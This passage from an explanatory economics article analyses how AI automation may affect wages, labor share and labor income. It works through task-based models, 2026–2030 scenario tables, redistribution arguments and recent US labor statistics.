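Chips, memory and power plants take time to build, but people can build more of them. They cannot make more land or minerals, and Korinek and Suh suggest that matter, or equivalently energy, may be the ultimate limit. To include such a fixed resource, M, they multiply the combined output of all tasks, raised to the power α, by M raised to the power 1 − α. The owners of the resource then always receive a share 1 − α of output. Once labor has lost its scarcity, the wage and the return on capital are

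w = R = α · A · [ M / (K + L) ]^(1−α)

Each additional unit of capital now lowers both the wage and the return on capital, because the same amount of compute has to serve more machines. Unlike in the basic model, households stop accumulating capital once the return falls to 0.14, the minimum they accept. The capital stock needed to keep labor scarce continues to rise with automation, so it eventually exceeds the actual stock. By Proposition 10, this happens in finite time even if some tasks always remain for people, provided the share of those tasks tends to zero. The wage ends at 0.14, a tenth of its initial level, instead of 0.5.

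Korinek and Suh simulate this with a 10 percent share for the fixed resource and a constant rate of automation, and find that wages peak after about 10 years and labor loses its scarcity after 25. The proposition implies the direction of these changes, but the parameters they list do not produce these dates. After 25 years of automation at the business-as-usual rate of 1 percent a year, people would still do about 31 percent of tasks. Labor would then be scarce as long as capital per worker exceeded 2.3 units, and the economy starts with 4.6. If M is one unit, capital at that boundary would return about 40 percent a year, so households would accumulate more, and automation would take many centuries to overtake them. The simulation must therefore use much faster automation or a much scarcer resource, unless it contains an error.

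The outcome also depends on productivity, A, staying constant. If AI automates research, A rises and can lift wages again. Korinek and Suh think such progress and resource limits will probably both matter, but they leave a model that combines them to future work. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, but accepts that finite resources undermine the guarantee about total wages, because people in a zone without AGI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for those resources.

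## What the race means for labor income, with scenarios for 2026 to 2030

The wage is what one worker earns, labor income is the total paid to all workers, and the labor share is that total divided by output. Two identities connect them:

wage = labor share × output per worker

labor income = wage × number of people employed

The wage rises whenever output per worker grows by a larger percentage than the labor share falls. In Korinek and Suh's 2024 model everybody works, so the wage and labor income always move together. If people can lose their jobs, the average wage of those still employed can rise while labor income does not.

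### When a falling labor share raises the wage

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling both capital and labor doubles output, the wage-maximizing labor share depends only on capital per worker. While the labor share is above that level, automation raises the wage because it increases output per worker by a larger percentage than it reduces the labor share. Once the share is below that level, further automation lowers the wage.

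This is the hump in the 2024 model, measured by the labor share instead of the automated share. With σ = 0.5, Korinek and Suh's formulas give a wage-maximizing labor share of

½ · [ 1 + 1/√(1 + K/L) ]

In Korinek and Suh's model, if capital is held fixed at its starting level of 4.6, automation raises wages until labor's share of income falls to 71 percent, and lowers them after that. This threshold falls toward 50 percent as capital per worker grows. Labor starts with 66 percent of income, so the economy is already slightly past the wage peak.

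Autor and Kausik reach the opposite conclusion about real economies. They estimate that the labor share is above the wage-maximizing level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labor share would raise the average wage by 2.4 percent, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth from 1954 to 2019.

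The theorem is more secure than these estimates, which depend on the unit used to measure capital. The estimating formula calculates the output gained from a lower labor share using the logarithm of capital per hour of work. The US result corresponds to roughly $180 of capital per hour. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars, with the estimated coefficient unchanged, reverses the sign, so that a falling labor share lowers wages. Korinek and Suh avoid this problem by assuming that one unit of capital does exactly the work of one unit of labor.

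The estimate also does not carry over to fast automation. If the labor share fell from 60 to 45 percent, an elasticity of 2.4 would imply that wages nearly double. In the scenario below, the labor share falls by the same amount, but wages rise by only about 10 percent. The theorem also compares technologies at a given amount of capital, whereas the race depends on how capital grows. If capital grows fast enough, wages can rise forever even as the labor share falls far below its wage-maximizing level and approaches zero.

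### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies a task model to the US economy between 2026 and 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of a company with a stake in the subject, published the paper, but the authors say the views are their own. The paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios. The table compares each scenario in 2030 with a path without AI.

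| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks now done by or with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects, automates 90 percent of them, and creates no new tasks for people. The average wage rises by almost 10 percent, but about 8 percent fewer people have jobs, so labor income barely changes. Nearly all the additional output goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises by 81 percent.

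Labor income also shifts between workers. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employ 62 percent of workers. Their wages end up 11.5 percent below the path without AI, while wages in other occupations end up 34 percent above it. Counting lost jobs, cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less.

The speed of wage adjustment determines how much of the loss comes through lower wages and how much through unemployment. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately, they would be 42 percent lower than without AI, with almost no additional unemployment. If they adjusted very slowly, they would be 3 percent higher, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Stable pay among people who still have jobs is therefore weak evidence that workers are doing well.

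As in the 2024 model, other occupations gain because work that machines cannot do becomes more valuable. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does not affect those occupations at all. They leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030.

### How the supply of capital divides the gains

Productivity gains are divided between workers and the owners of capital. With the paper's starting income shares of 60 percent for labor and 40 percent for capital, each 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital lowers the wage by about two thirds of a percent. In the substantial scenario, productivity gains would raise the wage by 5.5 percent if the rental price stayed the same. But automation increases the demand for capital, which raises the rental price by 4.6 percent and reduces the wage gain to about 2 percent.

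How far the rental price of capital rises depends on how readily people supply more capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the rental price. They take this upward-sloping supply from *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021). In textbook models with a single representative household, people save until the return on capital falls back to a fixed level, so automation cannot raise the return permanently. In *Uneven Growth*, households occasionally lose their fortunes and start again, so the economy holds more capital only if the return stays higher. Part of the gain from automation then goes to wealth owners permanently, and wages can stagnate or fall even in the long run.

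The next table shows the extreme scenario under other assumptions about the supply of capital. Changes are again relative to the path without AI, and the labor income column is calculated from the paper's figures for GDP and the labor share.

| Rise in capital per 1% rise in its price | Capital stock | Net return on capital | Average wage | Labor share | Labor income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +34% | 10.3% | −9% | 41% | −17% |
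| 3% (baseline) | +56% | 8.3% | +10% | 45% | about 0 |
| 6% | +67% | 7.5% | +18% | 47% | +7% |
| Unlimited | +82% | 6.5% | +30% | 49% | +17% |

The labor share falls steeply in every row, but wages range from 9 percent lower to 30 percent higher, so the same fall in the share can come with either lower or higher wages.

The baseline value of 3 is a judgment. It is half the value that Moll and colleagues use, because their economy takes decades to adjust. It is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. Korinek and colleagues justify this by noting that investors around the world finance compute and that builders can install it in a year or two. But the model has only one kind of capital, so compute cannot crowd out factories and housing. The model also leaves out the higher return that savers may require when the economy grows quickly, an effect that Korinek and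 colleagues say could raise the return on capital substantially. Both omissions probably make the wage gains too large.

If the supply of capital is fully elastic, standard models imply that all the long-run gains from automation go to labor. Competition makes firms pass on their cost savings, and since the price of capital cannot rise, wages must rise instead. The same reasoning explains the upper limit on wages in the 2024 model.

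That argument requires the return on capital to fall as people build more machines. At full automation in the 2024 model, the return and the wage both stay at 0.5 however much people save. The 2026 scenarios are consistent with this because they remain far from full automation.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) uses the extreme scenario to argue that workers can earn as much as before while receiving a smaller share of a much larger economy. Tabarrok extends the scenarios to ten years with the paper's code and finds that only the modest scenario requires a transfer to keep labor as a whole from losing.

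The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the supply of capital. In the first row of the table above, labor income falls by about a sixth even though GDP is 21 percent higher. The result also depends on which assumptions are combined. Korinek and colleagues describe a case with the substantial scenario's AI capabilities, the extreme scenario's job disruption and a capital response of 1 percent. GDP rises by 7 percent, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain. Another weakness of the ten-year extension is that it keeps robots out of the other occupations for a decade, and workers' gains come from those occupations.

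Tabarrok acknowledges that total labor income does not show differences among workers. In the extreme scenario, restoring cognitive workers' income would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. Tabarrok considers this less daunting than it looks. Over ten years, retiring accountants need not retrain, because young people can become nurses instead. Governments could also shift taxes from labor to consumption. With a labor share of 45 percent, each dollar shifted would leave workers 55 cents better off, because owners of capital would pay that amount.

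The tax calculation assumes that workers' share of consumption equals their share of GDP, which Tabarrok expects only in the long run. During an investment boom, owners reinvest much of their income, so a consumption tax would fall more heavily on workers. Lower taxes on wages also wouldn't help people without jobs, who Tabarrok agrees would still need payments. Tabarrok cites US unemployment benefits as a precedent, which reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020. That level was temporary and is little more than a quarter of the amount required here.

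### What the US data can show so far

The US labor share is at a record low. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* measures labor's share of business output instead, so the difference between the two figures does not show a decline between quarters.

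Real wages have been flat or slightly lower. Inflation-adjusted hourly compensation fell 0.1 percent over the year to the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), and real hourly earnings fell 0.7 percent over the year to September (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*). Output per hour grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). If productivity grows by 2 percent and real pay does not grow, the labor share must fall by about 2 percent, or one percentage point. Flat wages and the falling labor share are therefore largely the same fact and should not be counted as two separate signs of automation.

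Several other causes could produce this pattern. In the second quarter, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.6 percent before inflation but fell at a rate of 3.3 percent after it, so consumer prices were rising at about 6 percent a year. The Federal Reserve's Barr pointed out in a speech that the labor share began to fall in 2001, long before current AI (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that corporate profits rose 9 percent in the second quarter alone. If rising profits reflect market power, Autor and Kausik expect a falling labor share to reduce wages directly, without the offsetting gain in output that automation brings.

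The economy does not yet resemble the extreme scenario. Productivity growth is ordinary, and unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, although payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to Gould, in *A weakening labor market*. This does not rule the scenario out, because almost all the divergence in Korinek and colleagues' simulations comes after 2027. The official series also can't identify the race, because they don't measure how many tasks machines have taken over or separate the return on new capital from monopoly profits.

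### Automated research

Faster saving cannot prevent the wage collapse at full automation, but with identical workers and no fixed resource, any increase in productivity, A, raises the wage floor. In an extension, Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well as production. By Proposition 11, growth then accelerates without limit once

automated share of research > (1 − automated share of production) × (1 − θ)

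where θ measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders new discoveries. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that corresponds to 1 − θ = 3.1, meaning that ideas become much harder to find. With this value and 61 percent of production automated, the right-hand side is 1.2, so even fully automated research would not be enough. With 90 percent of production automated, machines would need to do only 31 percent of research.

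Past the threshold, output and wages become infinite in finite time, which is impossible in a real economy. The proof leaves out fixed resources and assumes that tasks substitute for each other more easily than in the basic model. Korinek and Suh also simulate complementary production tasks and find that wages still grow explosively, although the labor share keeps falling.

After a wage collapse from 1.40 to 0.5, productivity would have to grow 2.8-fold to restore the old wage, which would take about a century at 1 percent a year or about 20 years at 5 percent. Korinek and colleagues find that AI's contribution to research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. They consider this a lower bound because their model leaves out the possibility that research speeds up automation itself.

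### Limits on automation

A government could also keep some tasks for people after machines become able to do them. Proposition 12 gives the constant rate of automation that maximizes long-run wage growth. With the paper's parameters, that rate is 9 percent a year. In the 20-year AGI scenario, limiting automation to this rate has no effect until about year 14, because technology has not yet automated more than the limit allows. After that, the government holds automation back, and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing.

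Maximizing wage growth does not preserve the labor share. The table applies the model's formulas to slower rates of automation.

| Rate of automation per year | Long-run wage growth per year | Long-run labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 40% |
| 4.5% | 9% | 20% |
| 9% | 18% | 0% |

A government that wanted to protect the labor share would therefore choose much slower automation than one that wanted to raise wages, and would have to accept much slower wage growth. It would also need to know the economy's productivity, because if A were 0.2 instead of 0.5, automating at 9 percent would cause the collapse the policy is meant to prevent.

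The limit reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy loses almost 100 percent of its potential output. Growth approaches 18 percent with or without the limit, but the restricted economy gets there so slowly that it falls further and further behind. Once the loss reaches 90 percent, a transfer of one tenth of unrestricted output would give workers as much as the restricted economy produces in total. Limits then make sense mainly if governments cannot tax and distribute the income from capital, or if people value human work for its own sake. Korinek and Suh also doubt that every limit would last. If machines became much fairer judges than people, for example, it would be hard to justify leaving trials to human judges.

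### When machines can replace only some workers

The 2024 model as described so far assumes that every worker can do every human task. In another extension, Korinek and Suh let workers differ in the most complex task they can perform. Once the automation frontier passes a worker's limit, machines can do everything that worker can do. If task complexity has no upper limit and the frontier keeps advancing, a shrinking group of highly skilled workers earns ever more, while everyone else's wages fall to the floor. Workers with more human capital lose more when the frontier passes their limit.

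Korinek and Suh put the wage floor at A, or 0.5, but their own formulas imply a lower one. Replaceable workers do the same tasks as machines, so their wage equals the return on capital, which is below A as long as skilled workers are scarce. If machines can do 80 percent of tasks and capital has grown until its return is 0.14, skilled workers earn 4.16 and replaceable workers earn 0.14. With half of all workers in each group, the average wage is 2.15, well above the original 1.40, but half of the workforce earns a tenth of what it used to.

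In this extension, more capital still raises total labor income, but it also lowers the return on each machine, which lowers the wage of every worker a machine can replace.
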